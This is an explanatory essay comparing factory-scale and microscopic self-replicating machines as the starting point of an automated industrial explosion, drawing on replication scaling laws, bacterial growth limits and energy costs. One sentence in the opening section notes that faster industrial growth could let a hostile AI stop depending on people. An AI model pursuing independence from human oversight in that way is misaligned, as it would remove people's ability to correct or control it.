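# Would a self-replicating industrial economy start from human-scale factories or from much smaller replicators?

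## What is being asked, and how replicating economies are measured

A self-replicating economy is one whose machines can make more of themselves, from mining to final assembly, without human labour. Industry already makes nearly all of its own equipment, but people run every stage, and the population grows slowly. If artificial intelligence (AI) took over that labour, growth would be limited by how fast machines can make more machines. Production would then compound, and improving technology would shorten each round of copying. Davidson and Hadshar call this accelerating growth an industrial explosion (*The Industrial Explosion*, 2025). For comparison, the economist Robin Hanson, in *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, puts the current doubling time of the human economy at about fifteen years and that of the farming era at about a thousand.

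People who expect such growth disagree about how it would begin. Some think it would begin with ordinary industry, in factories much like today's but without human workers. Robots would mine ore, run steel mills and chip plants, and assemble more robots, trucks and machine tools. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses standard data on US industry to argue that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year.

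The other view is that the economy could start from microscopic replicators modelled on living cells. A single-celled alga is in effect a factory a few thousandths of a millimetre across. It runs on sunlight, takes its materials from water and air, and makes a complete copy of itself without suppliers, roads or power lines. Engineered cells, or tougher machines of similar size, might multiply in the open in the same way. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, treats living things as only a lower bound on what such machines could do. Its main example is the ribosome, the molecular machine that builds a cell's proteins and, through them, harder materials such as bone. In the comments on Davidson and Hadshar's *The Industrial Explosion* on the forum LessWrong, one reader asked why anyone should expect much of a big-robot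 phase, since a superintelligent AI might find very small machines easier to develop than humanoid robots.

The answer matters mainly because it affects how fast the economy could grow. Davidson and Hadshar argue that fast growth could give the country leading in AI and robotics a decisive economic and military advantage over everyone else. In the podcast conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss the claim that having an economy twice the size of a rival's could amount to a thirty-year technological lead. If two economies start at the same size and double every year, a one-year head start would make one twice as large as the other. Growth speed also affects how soon a hostile AI could do without people, because an AI that depends on them for power and repairs would first need its own industry. However, *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be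 Right*, an essay about the engineer Eric Drexler's proposals for molecular machines, holds that the size of the machines changes little, because self-copying robot factories would have very similar practical implications.

### Where the idea comes from

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann set out to show what logical organisation a self-reproducing machine would need. He described one version informally, as a machine in a "sea" of spare parts, and worked out a rigorous version on a grid of cells that can each take 29 states. Moore's *Artificial Living Plants* (1956) proposed a machine with economic value. It would sit on the seashore, make its own wires, gears and relays from air, sea water and sand, copy itself using sunlight, and eventually be harvested for a material such as magnesium. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) lists this as the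 first known suggestion for a practical use of such machines. A 1980 NASA summer study, published as *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (edited by Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), proposed an automated factory on the Moon that would build further factories from local materials. Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) proposed a molecular-scale replicator called the assembler, which would build products, including copies of itself, with molecular precision. The lunar factory is a clear precursor of the first view and the assembler of the second. Moore's plant fits neither neatly, since it consists of ordinary machinery but would live on air, sea water and sunlight as an alga does.

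### Replicators, closure and seeds

A replicator is a machine, an organism or a set of factories that can make a complete working copy of itself. Von Neumann's machine does this by using a description of itself, stored on a memory tape, in two ways. It first follows the description as instructions. The tape specifies a part, and the machine picks parts out of the sea, tests each one, throws back the wrong ones and joins the right ones together until it has built a second body with a blank tape. The parent then copies its own tape onto the blank one without carrying out the instructions, and its last instruction switches the offspring on. Because the tape is copied, it does not have to describe itself. This answers an old objection that no machine could replicate, since it would have to contain a description of itself, which would have to contain a description of the description, and so on.

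Freitas and Merkle use "replication" only for exact, planned copying of this kind, and "reproduction" for copying that allows heritable variation. Living things need that variation to evolve, but an engineer would mostly want to prevent it.

Replication is easier when the surroundings supply more of what a system needs. The NASA group imagined a robot that duplicates itself by inserting a fuse into another robot that is otherwise complete. The robot replicates in a sense, but nearly all of the manufacturing has happened elsewhere. The useful measure is closure, which is the share of its own parts, materials, energy and information that a replicating system supplies itself. The fuse-inserting robot has almost none. Von Neumann's machine does its own assembly but is given finished components, which Freitas and Gilbreath identify as the conceptual weakness of his model. Their own standard is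 whether a factory can provide itself with every material, part and assembly technique it needs to operate. A fully closed system imports nothing and works from raw surroundings. An alga does this with sunlight, air, water and dissolved minerals, which makes it an environmental replicator, meaning one that takes all its inputs from its surroundings.

Imports can limit growth even when closure is nearly full. Suppose a 100-tonne factory makes 99% of its own mass and imports the last tonne as computer chips. A million copies need a million tonnes of chips, and once existing stocks run out, the chip supply limits how fast the factories can multiply.

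A replicating system grows from a first set of machines called its seed. NASA's seed was to weigh 100 tons and run entirely on lunar resources, using materials-processing techniques that engineers already had. A seed on Earth can be less self-sufficient. *It's time for a self-reproducing machine*, a proposal for an automated workshop called the Autofac, observes that the smallest technological system now able to copy itself is the entire economy. Nobody can duplicate that as a first step, but a much smaller machine can begin copying itself if people buy what it cannot make.

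### Growth rates and doubling times

If every replicator adds to the population at the same steady rate, a population that starts at N₀ reaches N₀e^(gt) after time t, where g is the growth rate. The doubling time is ln 2 divided by g, or about 0.69/g. The growth rate is therefore 0.69 per year for a population that doubles once a year and about 127 per year for one that doubles every two days.

A millionfold increase takes about twenty doublings, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. That is 20 years at one doubling a year, or 40 days at one every two days. A seed a thousand times smaller needs only ten more doublings, which add 20 days at the faster rate and a decade at the slower one.

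Moore proposed doubling time as the general test for choosing among materials and processes. A designer using this test might accept a wasteful chemical process if it made the machine simpler to copy. He thought his plants would be very successful if they doubled in six months or a year, but a poor investment if they took as long to double as money does at compound interest. He also insisted on subtracting machines lost to internal failures, earthquakes and hurricanes.

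Quoted doubling times may depend on unstated assumptions, such as when new machines start work. If a factory can build the equivalent of all its own equipment in a year, but none of the new equipment is useful until the whole copy is finished, the doubling time is a year. If each new machine is put to work making more equipment as soon as it is built, growth compounds within the year and the doubling time falls to about eight months.

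Another is reinvestment. Replying to a comment under *The Industrial Explosion*, one of its two authors noted that today's economy reinvests only about 20% of its output and consumes the rest, whereas their estimates implicitly assume that all output is reinvested. At today's share, doublings would take five times as long. The Von Neumann growth rate, a measure used by economists, makes this assumption explicit. It is the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output. Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates it from government tables of what each industry buys from the others and figures on how much equipment each industry needs and how quickly that equipment wears out. The result is a ceiling for a given set of production methods, and actual growth would be lower the more people consumed.

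### Factories first, small machines later

Davidson and Hadshar set out the most common statement of the factory view, a sequence of three stages. They present their paper as a rough research note, shared for feedback, and say they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions.

The first stage is AI-directed human labour. Workers wear cameras and microphones, and AI systems use the data to advise each worker in real time, improve processes across whole factories and coordinate large projects. Davidson and Hadshar guess at a total gain of about tenfold, combining a factor of two from more productive workers, three from better-run organisations and two from office workers moving into manual jobs. The last factor looks doubtful. As a commenter under *The Industrial Explosion* pointed out, manual workers already far outnumber knowledge workers worldwide, so even a complete switch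 could not double their number. This stage gives a one-time gain and involves no replication, because AI cannot manufacture more human workers.

Replication starts with the second stage, fully autonomous robot factories. Robots gradually take over physical tasks until they can do all of them, including making more robots. Davidson and Hadshar think individual robots probably could not copy themselves. They expect the replicator to be a set of factories whose machines make parts for one another and can copy themselves only collectively. Many of the machines might be humanoid at first, because most existing equipment suits human bodies, but they expect large gains from later dropping that constraint. They tentatively put the first doubling times at around a year.

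The third stage is nanotechnology, which here means very small machines that can build a very wide range of structures. Ordinary factories would eventually reach a physical limit on how fast they can build. Smaller objects are faster to build, so designers would keep shrinking the machines, and the doubling time might eventually fall to days or weeks. Davidson and MacAskill call the later stages "autonomous replicators" and "atomically precise manufacturing", but put them in the same order.

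The stages may not follow strictly in order. *The Industrial Explosion* notes that none of them is inevitable, since people may choose to stop. In the discussion under the paper, one of its authors granted some chance of skipping the robots and going straight to nanotechnology or small-scale biotechnology, and agreed that the third stage should cover both. The author also explained that the paper assumes abundant AI labour at the level of the best human experts and nothing stronger. Many of the readers who expected tiny machines from the start were assuming a far more capable AI, so part of the disagreement about machines is about how capable the AI designing them would be.

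### Three questions and three meanings of size

Asking whether a self-replicating economy would start big or small combines at least three questions: which replicator works first, which produces most of the growth, and which remains at the end. The answers can differ. Suppose robot factories come first and double five times, to 32 times their original size, and their laboratories then produce a small replicator that doubles every two days. If energy and materials allowed, the small replicators could within months outweigh everything the factories had built.

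A proposal in the comments under *The Industrial Explosion* separates the questions in another way, by having tiny replicators do most of the growing and large machines most of the work. It starts with a thousand engineered organisms like fruit flies, weighing a milligram each, that double every two days. Their combined mass of one gram would have to grow by a factor of 10¹⁵ to match that of ten billion 100-kilogram robots, which takes about 50 doublings, or 100 days. An industry that doubles yearly would grow by about a fifth in that time. The insects would then merge, by something like metamorphosis, into large biological robots that build ordinary mines and factories. One of the paper's authors replied that metamorphosis seems to transform one organism at a time, and that bigger and more sophisticated organisms reproduce more slowly. The merging step is indeed the weak point, because without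 it the scheme produces a large mass of insects but no robots to build the mines and factories.

To count as first, a replicator also has to make something useful. Microbes have replicated for billions of years without setting off an industrial explosion, because they just make more microbes. Davidson and Hadshar require that a replicator be able to make the machines that make the machines, and so on, until it can produce everything in a modern economy. They doubt that anything as simple as a bacterium could do this.

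"Small" is ambiguous too. It can describe the parts of a system, the smallest unit that copies itself, or the system as a whole.

| System | Working parts | Self-copying unit | Whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algae in a pond | Molecules | One cell | The population in the pond |
| Moore's seashore plant | Gears, wires, relays | One machine | A population along the coast |
| NASA's lunar factory | Ordinary machine parts | A factory grown from a 100-ton seed | A growing group of factories |
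| Present-day industry | From transistors to excavators | Roughly the entire economy | The same |
| Nanofactory, a proposed visible-sized factory with molecular machinery | Molecules | One factory, if it can build another | As many as people build |

The argument that small things copy themselves faster is chiefly about the size of the self-copying unit, so evidence about small parts supports it only if the unit shrinks along with them. Industry already makes chips with features tens of nanometres across or less, but the plant that prints them may be hundreds of metres long and depends on thousands of suppliers. Insect-sized robots working in that plant would not make the self-copying unit any smaller. Even if the unit is small, a large population of such units may not behave like a small thing, since a dense enough population of algae shades itself.

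## Why smaller machines might copy themselves faster

Smaller machines might copy themselves faster because their parts have less distance to travel. A robot arm building a machine spends much of its time moving parts. Suppose the arm and everything around it shrink to a tenth of their length, while the hand keeps moving at the same speed. Each movement then takes a tenth of the time. The smaller machine has just as many parts, so copying it takes the same number of movements and is finished in a tenth of the time.

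Copying time t is therefore proportional to length L. If the design and materials stay the same, mass M is proportional to the cube of length, so copying time rises with the cube root of mass:

t ∝ L ∝ M^(1/3)

On this rule a replicator with a thousand times the mass takes ten times as long to copy itself.

The rule assumes that speed stays fixed as the machine shrinks, so small parts must accelerate much harder. Materials can withstand this because the stress in a moving part is proportional to its length times its acceleration, and the two changes cancel. Power is more of a problem. A machine a tenth as long that keeps the same speed starts and stops ten times as often, so it needs ten times as much power per kilogram unless it recovers the energy from each stop. If power per kilogram stays fixed instead, a millionfold reduction in length makes movements 10,000 times quicker rather than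 a million. In that case cutting and bending get no faster, because the energy they need per kilogram of metal doesn't depend on the size of the workpiece.

A second argument is that smaller machines have more surface area per kilogram. A one-metre cube with the density of water has 0.006 square metres of surface per kilogram, a one-millimetre cube has 6, and a cube a thousandth of a millimetre across has 6,000. Davidson and Hadshar point out that smaller objects can therefore absorb more material per unit of mass. They can also shed more heat. If material enters at a fixed rate per square metre, the time a machine needs to take in its own mass is again proportional to its length, so this argument gives the same cube-root rule. In one of Freitas and Merkle's molecular designs, it becomes harder to pass enough power and material through the device's walls within a given copying time as the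 device gets larger, although the design as drawn is far from the point where this would matter.

### What the rule leaves open

Both arguments compare one size with another, but neither gives the copying time at a particular size, which can vary enormously. Freitas and Merkle describe a factory that builds in 30 stages, each of which joins eight pieces into one piece twice as long. The first stage starts with blocks a nanometre (a millionth of a millimetre) across and takes 100 billionths of a second per operation. The last stage joins half-metre pieces into a metre-sized product and takes 100 seconds. The factory is about 4 metres long and fills 16 cubic metres, so at one cubic metre every 100 seconds it would produce its own volume in 1,600 seconds, or just under half an hour.

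One calculation describes a van-sized factory with small parts that would copy itself about as fast as a bacterium. Nobody has built one, but small parts may be enough for fast copying even when the self-copying unit is large. In the calculation, material moves through every stage at only about a centimetre per second. Conveyor belts and robot arms in ordinary factories already move much faster, so travel distance is unlikely to be the main reason those factories would need months or years to reproduce their own equipment.

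The cube-root rule also assumes that the same design works at every size, which may be roughly true for modest reductions. *It's time for a self-reproducing machine* proposes the Autofac, an automated workshop that is an ordinary machine shop scaled down from 6,250 kg in 125 cubic metres to 50 kg in one cubic metre. It is a fifth as long, so by the cube-root rule it should copy itself five times faster. The proposal estimates a copying time of about a month, and gives faster replication, rather than lower cost or complexity, as the real reason for simplifying the design.

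Manufacturing methods have to change at smaller scales. Foresight Institute's *Scaling KSRM Design Considerations* considers having machine tools make smaller machine tools, generation after generation, until they reach molecular size. Machine parts have to be accurate to a small fraction of their own width, so the permitted error shrinks to the size of an atom when the parts are little more than halfway down to molecular size. Melted material also cools very fast at small scales, which makes it easier to control when it melts but harder to control where. Foresight Institute expects builders to switch to depositing and removing metal electrically.

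### The data on mass and copying time

Freitas and Merkle collected masses and replication times for 126 biological species and nine actual or proposed artificial systems. The masses span nearly 20 orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. The line they draw through the data is

t = 1.78 × 10⁷ seconds × M^(1/4),

with M in kilograms. A one-kilogram replicator on this line takes about seven months. The table compares the line with the times that designers assumed for several proposed machines. Among them are NASA's lunar factory, a self-copying space probe that Freitas proposed, and the solar-powered desert robots that Lackner and Wendt described in 1995.

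| Replicator | Mass | Time on the line | Time in the design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freitas's space probe | 443 tonnes | 14.5 years | 53.7 years |
| NASA's lunar factory | 100 tonnes | 10 years | 1 year |
| Lackner and Wendt's robots | 20 kg | 14 months | about 140 days |
| Anything of insect size | 1 mg | 6.5 days | – |
| Bacterium | 10⁻¹⁵ kg | 53 minutes | – |

The exponent is a quarter, not the third that the mechanical argument predicts, so a thousandfold increase in mass lengthens copying by a factor of 5.6 instead of 10. Freitas and Merkle follow a theory that traces the quarter to the branching networks, such as blood vessels, that supply large bodies. Combustion engines and electric motors have no such networks, and their performance scales with the cube root of mass. Freitas and Merkle also report an analysis by the engineer J. Storrs Hall, who showed that a staged factory must follow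 the cube-root rule if every stage is a scale model of the next. Adding a stage that doubles the factory's length makes it eight times as heavy but only quadruples its output, so it takes twice as long to produce its own mass. Hall found that a factory could in principle match the quarter-power rule if its channels changed in length and width by different factors, but he left open whether anyone could design real machinery that way.

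The line is accurate enough to compare a bacterium with a factory, but not to decide whether a factory would need one year or ten, which is the difference that matters most for how fast an automated economy could grow. According to Freitas and Merkle, the three large designs all lie close to the line, and they do look close on a chart covering 20 orders of magnitude. However, the time NASA assumed for its lunar factory is a tenth of what the line gives, the desert robots' time is a third, and the probe's is nearly four times as long. The probe is 4.4 times as heavy as the lunar factory, which on the line should make it about 1.5 times slower, but its designer assumed it would be 54 times slower.

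The three designs are also not evidence that large machines copy themselves slowly, because their copying times are assumed, not measured. The mass given for the desert robots is doubtful as well. Freitas and Merkle describe a colony of specialised machines 10 to 30 cm across, with ovens, tracks and a large array of solar cells. Its population doubles every three to six months. The 20 kg on the chart looks like the mass of a single robot, but only the colony as a whole can copy itself. The colony is far heavier, and plotting its mass instead would move the point further from the line.

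The biological points are measurements, but of several different things. Freitas and Merkle's appendix lists gestation time for mammals and birds, time to first flowering for trees, time between divisions for bacteria and protozoa, and time from infection to the first new copy for viruses. A bacterium has doubled its mass by the time it divides, but an elephant calf, born after 22 months of gestation, weighs a few per cent of what its mother does and needs more than a decade to mature. Gestation time therefore greatly understates how long an elephant takes to produce another adult. It can also understate how fast large bodies can build tissue, since young animals of large species gain weight quickly. A growing economy depends on mass doubling time, which a chart of generation times shows only roughly.

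One artificial point comes from an experiment, and it lies far from the line. Freitas and Merkle describe a LEGO robot, built by Suthakorn, Cushing and Chirikjian in 2002–2003, that assembles a copy of itself in 135 seconds. The robot follows painted lines to three modules (two treads and a gripper with sensors), carries each to a marked spot and pushes it onto a fourth module, the controller. The copy switches itself on 20 seconds later and can repeat the process. If the robot weighs about a kilogram, the line overestimates its copying time by a factor of more than 100,000. The robot is fast because people had already made the four modules and placed them in known positions, so its closure is close to zero. Freitas and Merkle acknowledge the anomaly and say that copying time also depends on complexity, the number and size of parts, how disordered the feedstock is and how much of the work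 happens outside the machine.

Freitas and Merkle's own proposed molecular assembler is off the line in the opposite direction, copying itself more slowly than predicted. They calculate its mass at about 3.9 × 10⁻¹⁸ kg, for which the line gives a copying time of about 13 minutes. They estimate that the design is at least a thousand times slower than living things of its size, so it would take nine days or more. They still think that molecular replicators could eventually be 10 to 100 times more efficient than biological ones of equal size, though with more power used per kilogram. Differences in design have changed copying times by a factor of at least a thousand for the assembler and a hundred thousand for the LEGO robot. Under the quarter-power rule, mass has to change by a factor of 10¹² to change copying time by a factor of a thousand.

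### Would only small replicators repay investors?

Freitas and Merkle conclude from their chart that commercial replicators make economic sense only at microscopic size. They suppose that a machine shop or industrial park needs between a month and a year to make its own equivalent. A millionfold expansion, which requires 20 doublings, would then take roughly 2 to 20 years. Meanwhile, the owner pays skilled people to operate the machines remotely and has nothing to sell, and the factory may be nearly obsolete by the end. Venture investors usually look three to five years ahead. A molecular replicator that copied itself in 1,000 seconds would finish the same expansion within days.

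The book gives the time for 20 such copyings as 200,000 seconds, or about two and a half days, but 20 times 1,000 seconds is 20,000 seconds, or about five and a half hours. Correcting this error strengthens their case. The figure of 1,000 seconds is more questionable, since the one molecular assembler they designed in detail would take at least nine days per copy. At that rate, 20 copyings would take six months or more, which is still quick but no longer so far ahead of the fastest machine shop.

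The argument also relies on conditions that would not hold in an automated economy. AI would replace the paid operators. Later generations of machines could include improvements, so after ten years of growth the factories would not still be using ten-year-old designs. The owner could also earn money before the machines had multiplied a millionfold. *It's time for a self-reproducing machine* describes a workshop that sells custom metal parts whenever it is not copying itself. Even without such sales, a stock of useful machines that doubles every year gives a return of 100% a year, and investors accept far less. The millionfold figure applies to someone starting from one small seed, whereas an economy that automates its existing factories starts with a great deal of capital.

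Investors would also have to consider that faster copying gives replicators more chances to evolve in ways nobody intended, if their design allows variations that still work. Microscopic replicators might produce offspring up to a million times faster than large ones, so Freitas and Merkle consider small replicators the greater risk to the public.

### Ever smaller, or some best size?

Davidson and Hadshar predict ever smaller machines based on both the biological pattern and the surface argument. Taken alone, the scaling rules support this prediction down to any size, because they include nothing that gets worse as a machine shrinks.

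One argument in forum discussions of self-replicating factories is that the best size lies between a cell and a human-scale factory. On this argument, a cell copies itself in 20 minutes, while the human economy would take about 20 years. An automated factory could be much smaller than a human-scale one and gain most of the speed without being as small as a cell. For this intermediate size to be best, some disadvantage has to grow as machines get smaller. One possibility is the need for atomic tolerances. Another is that some functions need a minimum size. Shielding electronics against radiation, for example, takes centimetres of material.

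The best size may also depend on what the replicator builds with. Freitas conjectured in 1996 that a replicator works most efficiently when its inputs are about as large as its own parts, an idea that he and Merkle later restated. A robot made of centimetre-sized parts does best when supplied with centimetre-sized parts, because it must first join millimetre-sized ones together or cut large blocks down. A machine that starts from individual molecules should therefore have molecular parts. A large arm would be very slow at placing molecules one at a time, because the whole arm would have to move for each one. If the conjecture is right, small machines have an advantage when the inputs are air and water, but much less of one when the input is sheet steel.

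### Why large organisms grow more slowly

Maximum growth rates test the biological pattern better than generation times do, because they measure how fast an organism adds mass at the fastest-growing stage of its life. Data on these rates now cover more than 900 species and show a smaller advantage for small organisms than the Freitas–Merkle line does.

Among bacteria that feed on organic matter, the larger species grow faster. A very small cell has to spend a larger share of its material on its membrane and other components that do not shrink in proportion. The fastest of these bacteria come close to a limit that does not depend on cell size, because a cell cannot double faster than its ribosomes can. A ribosome builds protein at about 12 amino acids (the units of proteins) per second, and a ribosome with its helper proteins contains at most about 15,000, so making the protein for another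 takes around 20 minutes.

Among eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants, fungi and many single-celled organisms, larger species grow more slowly, but the effect is modest. In species that eat organic matter, growth rate falls with roughly the 0.2 power of mass, so a thousandfold increase in mass makes growth about four times slower. In species that live on sunlight, the power is below 0.1, and the same increase slows growth by less than a factor of two. Physical explanations based on surfaces or supply networks predict a steeper decline than either, with a power of a quarter to a third.

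The biologists who compiled the growth data suggest instead that larger species grow more slowly because they accumulate mutations that each slow growth very slightly. Natural selection can remove a harmful mutation only if the harm is large enough to stand out against chance, and chance matters more in small populations. Larger organisms have smaller effective population sizes, a measure of how strongly chance affects which genes persist. Effective population size falls by about four orders of magnitude from the smallest eukaryotes to the largest, so selection would remove these mutations in small species but not in large ones. Ciliates, a group of single-celled organisms, provide some support because they have unusually large effective populations and grow up to ten times faster than amoebae and similar cells of the same size.

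The hypothesis is unproven. It does not predict how steep the decline should be, and the supporting simulations show only that a gradual slowdown is plausible. But if it is even partly right, the slowness of large organisms is weak evidence about large machines. Engineers can remove flaws without waiting for selection, so a large machine need not carry the accumulated defects of a large animal. The mechanical argument would still stand, but the usual comparison of bacteria with elephants would support it less than it seems to.

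### What happens when small machines crowd together

The LessWrong user lorentz manifold, commenting on *The Industrial Explosion*, argued that small size has little to do with why microbes multiply quickly, because the metabolic rates of a hummingbird and an elephant differ by less than a factor of ten. A reply citing the language model GPT-5 put the difference at a hundredfold, which is nearer the truth. In animals, metabolism per kilogram generally falls with the quarter power of mass, which gives a factor of about 30 between a 4-gram bird and a 4-tonne elephant, and hummingbirds use far more energy in flight than at rest. lorentz manifold conceded that the example was weak, but added that evolution has favoured low resting metabolism to save energy, whereas an engineer would design for the fastest growth.

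The same commenter made a better argument, based on crowding. Heat and raw materials have to pass through the outer surface of a pile of machines, however small the machines are. Once tiny machines are close enough together to block one another, the pile exchanges heat and material like a single large body, unless something like an ocean carries the heat away. Large animals are an example, since their cells are small but packed together.

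A large machine can also have plenty of surface for its mass if it is flat. A sheet one millimetre thick with the density of water has two square metres of surface per kilogram, however wide it is. That is the same as a three-millimetre cube of the same density. Solar panels and leaves both make use of this. The surface argument is therefore a reason for replicators to be thin, but not necessarily small.

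How soon crowding would matter depends on how well the machines spread out. The commenter put the mass of everything humans have built at 1.1 trillion tonnes. Spread over the Earth, that comes to about two kilograms per square metre, or a layer a millimetre or two thick, rather than the centimetres the commenter estimated. The layer would still be hundreds of times as thick as a single-celled alga. A single layer of such cells over the whole planet would weigh about 2.5 billion tonnes, which a one-gram seed would reach after 51 doublings. Another nine doublings would match the mass of everything humans have built. If small replicators spread evenly as they multiplied, crowding would affect only those last nine doublings, but they would add more than 99% of the final mass.

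## How energy and materials limit copying speed at any size

No machine can copy itself faster than it can handle the energy that a copy takes to make. Size does not appear directly in this limit. What matters is how much energy it takes to produce each kilogram of machinery, from raw material to finished part, and how much power each kilogram handles once it is running. Dividing the energy by the power gives the own-mass production time:

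t = e / p,

with e in joules per kilogram and p in watts per kilogram. A watt is a joule per second, so the answer comes out in seconds. If a kilogram of machinery takes 100 million joules (100 MJ) to make and handles 10 watts, it must run for 10 million seconds, or about 116 days, to handle as much energy as its own production required.

Those figures come from lorentz manifold, who estimates in a comment under *The Industrial Explosion* that today's industry needs about 100 MJ/kg and handles between 1 and 10 W/kg. At 1 W/kg, industry would take 3.2 years to produce its own mass. The comment gives the time as several months to a year, which covers only the faster part of that range.

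If new machinery starts work at once, the stock doubles in 0.69 of the time a machine takes to produce its own mass. However, some of the machinery has to generate power for the rest. If generators take as much energy per kilogram to make as other machines, and supply as many watts per kilogram as those machines draw, then half of the industry's mass is generators and doubling takes twice as long. With this correction, the forum figures give doubling times from about 160 days to 4.4 years. Even these times require machines that almost never stand idle and an economy that reinvests nearly everything. Excavators today are parked between jobs much of the time, but lorentz manifold expects a highly capable AI to match every machine's output to what the next one needs.

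Both inputs are rough. When another reader asked for sources, lorentz manifold cited NASA's lunar factory study and two later papers on self-copying space probes. All three concern the Moon or asteroids, and two of them cover electronics only briefly. lorentz manifold had rarely seen estimates for a complete industry on Earth and suggested using the energy payback time of power systems as a stand-in. This is the time a power system takes to deliver the energy used to build it, so it is the own-mass production time of a generator. For today's solar panels it is about a year.

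Size affects copying speed mainly through p, the power a machine uses per kilogram. A smaller machine can use more power per kilogram if it can take in that power and shed the heat, but it still needs the same energy to break the chemical bonds in a kilogram of iron ore.

### Why the raw material matters

The same comment argues that living things grow fast mainly because e is low for them. Animals, fungi and many bacteria eat material that other organisms have already made, which is a little like building a factory from finished components found lying on the ground. lorentz manifold sorts feedstock, the material a replicator takes in, into three grades.

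| Feedstock | What the replicator must do | Rough energy cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ready-made organic matter | Join existing building blocks | A few MJ/kg |
| Gases and dissolved elements | Capture separate molecules and build organic compounds from them | Tens of MJ/kg |
| Solid rock | Crush or melt it, extract the useful elements and purify them | About 100 MJ/kg |

Data on microbes support the idea that better feedstock saves energy. Mehta and Kondev (2025) report in *What do the fundamental constants of physics tell us about life?* that many single-celled organisms use about 10 MJ for each kilogram of new biomass. They explain the figure by counting the chemical bonds a cell must form. A cell that makes its own amino acids forms about one new bond per atom, which takes roughly 33 MJ/kg. If its surroundings supply the amino acids, it forms about a tenth as many bonds and uses about a tenth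 of the energy.

But bacteria copy themselves faster than industry mostly because each kilogram of bacteria processes energy faster, and only in small part because their feedstock takes less energy to turn into a copy. *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication* (England, 2012) gives the heat released by the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* when it divides every 20 minutes in a rich broth. This works out to about 5 MJ per kilogram of dry mass, a twentieth of the forum figure for industry. The power is about 4,000 W/kg, which is 400 to 4,000 times the forum figure. Counting the water in the cell narrows the difference between these two factors, but power remains the larger one.

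Plants and algae are a more direct counterexample, because they build themselves from carbon dioxide, water and dissolved minerals. When one reply to lorentz manifold pointed to duckweed, a small floating plant, lorentz manifold answered that duckweed is unusually simple, with no stems or woody parts to build, and cited measured doubling times of 1.3 to 4.5 days. Binder notes in *The AI industrial explosion part 4* (2026) that the fastest microalgae and cyanobacteria (bacteria that live on light) double every couple of hours in good conditions. Feedstock that requires tens of megajoules of energy per kilogram therefore still allows very fast copying.

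Feedstock can also affect speed for reasons that have little to do with energy. According to the review *Systems and Photosystems*, models of microbial growth work well only if they include a limit on how much protein a cell can hold or support. Enzymes take up room that ribosomes could use. A cell that makes all its own ingredients needs more enzymes, so it has less room for ribosomes.

Replicators would also run out of ready-made feedstock. By lorentz manifold's figures, the biosphere contains about a trillion tonnes of it, roughly the mass of everything humans have built. After using it all, replicators would have to use air, water or rock.

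### The least energy that copying requires

Better technology can reduce the energy needed to make a product from natural raw materials, but not below the Gibbs free energy of synthesis, the minimum set by thermodynamics. Binder compares this minimum with current energy use for 123 materials. For most, the minimum is between a few and a few tens of MJ/kg. The best iron and aluminium plants already use about twice the minimum, and decades of engineering have barely changed that ratio.

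Other materials are further from their minimum energy. Copper's minimum is negative when the ore is a sulphide, because turning the sulphur into sulphuric acid releases more energy than freeing the metal takes. But producing a tonne of copper requires processing about 200 tonnes of rock, and grinding the rock takes far more energy than the chemistry. Getting closer to the minimum usually requires more equipment, such as extra stages to recover heat, and that equipment takes energy to build. Energy per kilogram could perhaps be several times lower than the forum's 100 MJ/kg, but not a thousand times lower. Copying much faster would therefore mainly require more power per kilogram.

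The Gibbs minimum is the same however long a process takes. England derived a minimum that does depend on speed, for the heat that a replicator must release. Any sequence of molecular events can in principle run backwards, but the more heat it released, the less likely the reverse becomes. For a bacterium that has just divided, the reverse would be for one of the two cells to turn back into the nutrients it came from. The less likely this is, the more heat division must release:

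Q/kT ≥ −ln P − ΔS.

Here Q is the heat, kT is the typical energy of random molecular motion, P is the probability of a reversal within one division time, and ΔS is the change in entropy of the cells and their broth.

England estimates P from the bonds that link amino acids into proteins. *E. coli* has about 1.6 billion of them. Each lasts about 600 years in water, but for a reversal they would all have to break within 20 minutes. England also argues that the surviving cell would almost certainly keep growing, so the most likely way back to a single cell is for it to divide again and for two cells to fall apart. The minimum is about 75 kT per bond, plus at most 10 kT for the change in entropy. The measured heat is 220 kT per bond, less than three times the minimum. The version published the following year puts the factor at about six, according to *Physicist finds that E. coli replicate close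 to thermodynamic limits of efficiency* (Trafton, 2013). Counting one disintegrating cell instead of two would account for most of the difference.

Trafton reports that the result suggests bacteria could grow much faster without breaking the second law of thermodynamics. Division time affects the minimum only through a logarithm, so if *E. coli* divided in two minutes instead of 20, the minimum would rise by about 5%.

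Durability has a similar effect, since a replicator that is less likely to fall apart must release more heat. England compares two self-copying molecules that double every hour by the same reaction, one made of RNA and the other of DNA. The RNA version needs to release at least 7 kilocalories per mole (a standard quantity of molecules), and the reaction supplies about 10. DNA lasts millions of times longer and would need to release 16, so it could not copy itself that fast with this reaction. A machine with a richer energy source could easily supply the difference.

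England's result may not limit growth rates. Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, accepts England's general method but disputes the usual reading of the result, in which a replicator's growth and decay rates set its minimum heat. When he extends the formula from one replicator to a population of n, the minimum heat per copy rises with the logarithm of n. This increase has no upper limit as the population grows, although for a population of a billion it is only about 21 kT per copy, which is trivial for a bacterium. Kolchinsky concludes that replicators cannot both multiply and turn back into their original ingredients at fixed rates per replicator. They can decay into waste products instead, but that is a separate process whose rate has no universal link to growth. On either reading, heat does not keep bacteria from dividing faster.

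### Why the fastest bacteria need about 500 seconds

The limit on bacteria comes from the speed of their chemistry. Mehta and Kondev put the shortest possible doubling time at about 500 seconds, and the fastest bacterium they cite, *Vibrio natriegens*, takes about 600. The bottleneck is again the copying of ribosomes. A ribosome's protein contains about 7,400 bonds between amino acids, and the fastest known ribosomes make about 20 bonds per second, so building it takes a little over six minutes. (The 20 minutes given earlier for ribosome copying also counts helper proteins and uses a slower building rate.)

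A cell can speed up most other work by adding more machines, but adding ribosomes does not speed up the copying of ribosomes, because the cell then has more of them to copy. *Fundamental limits on the rate of bacterial growth* (2021), which draws on protein measurements from *E. coli* at 36 growth rates, proposes that this places a firm limit on how fast a bacterium can grow.

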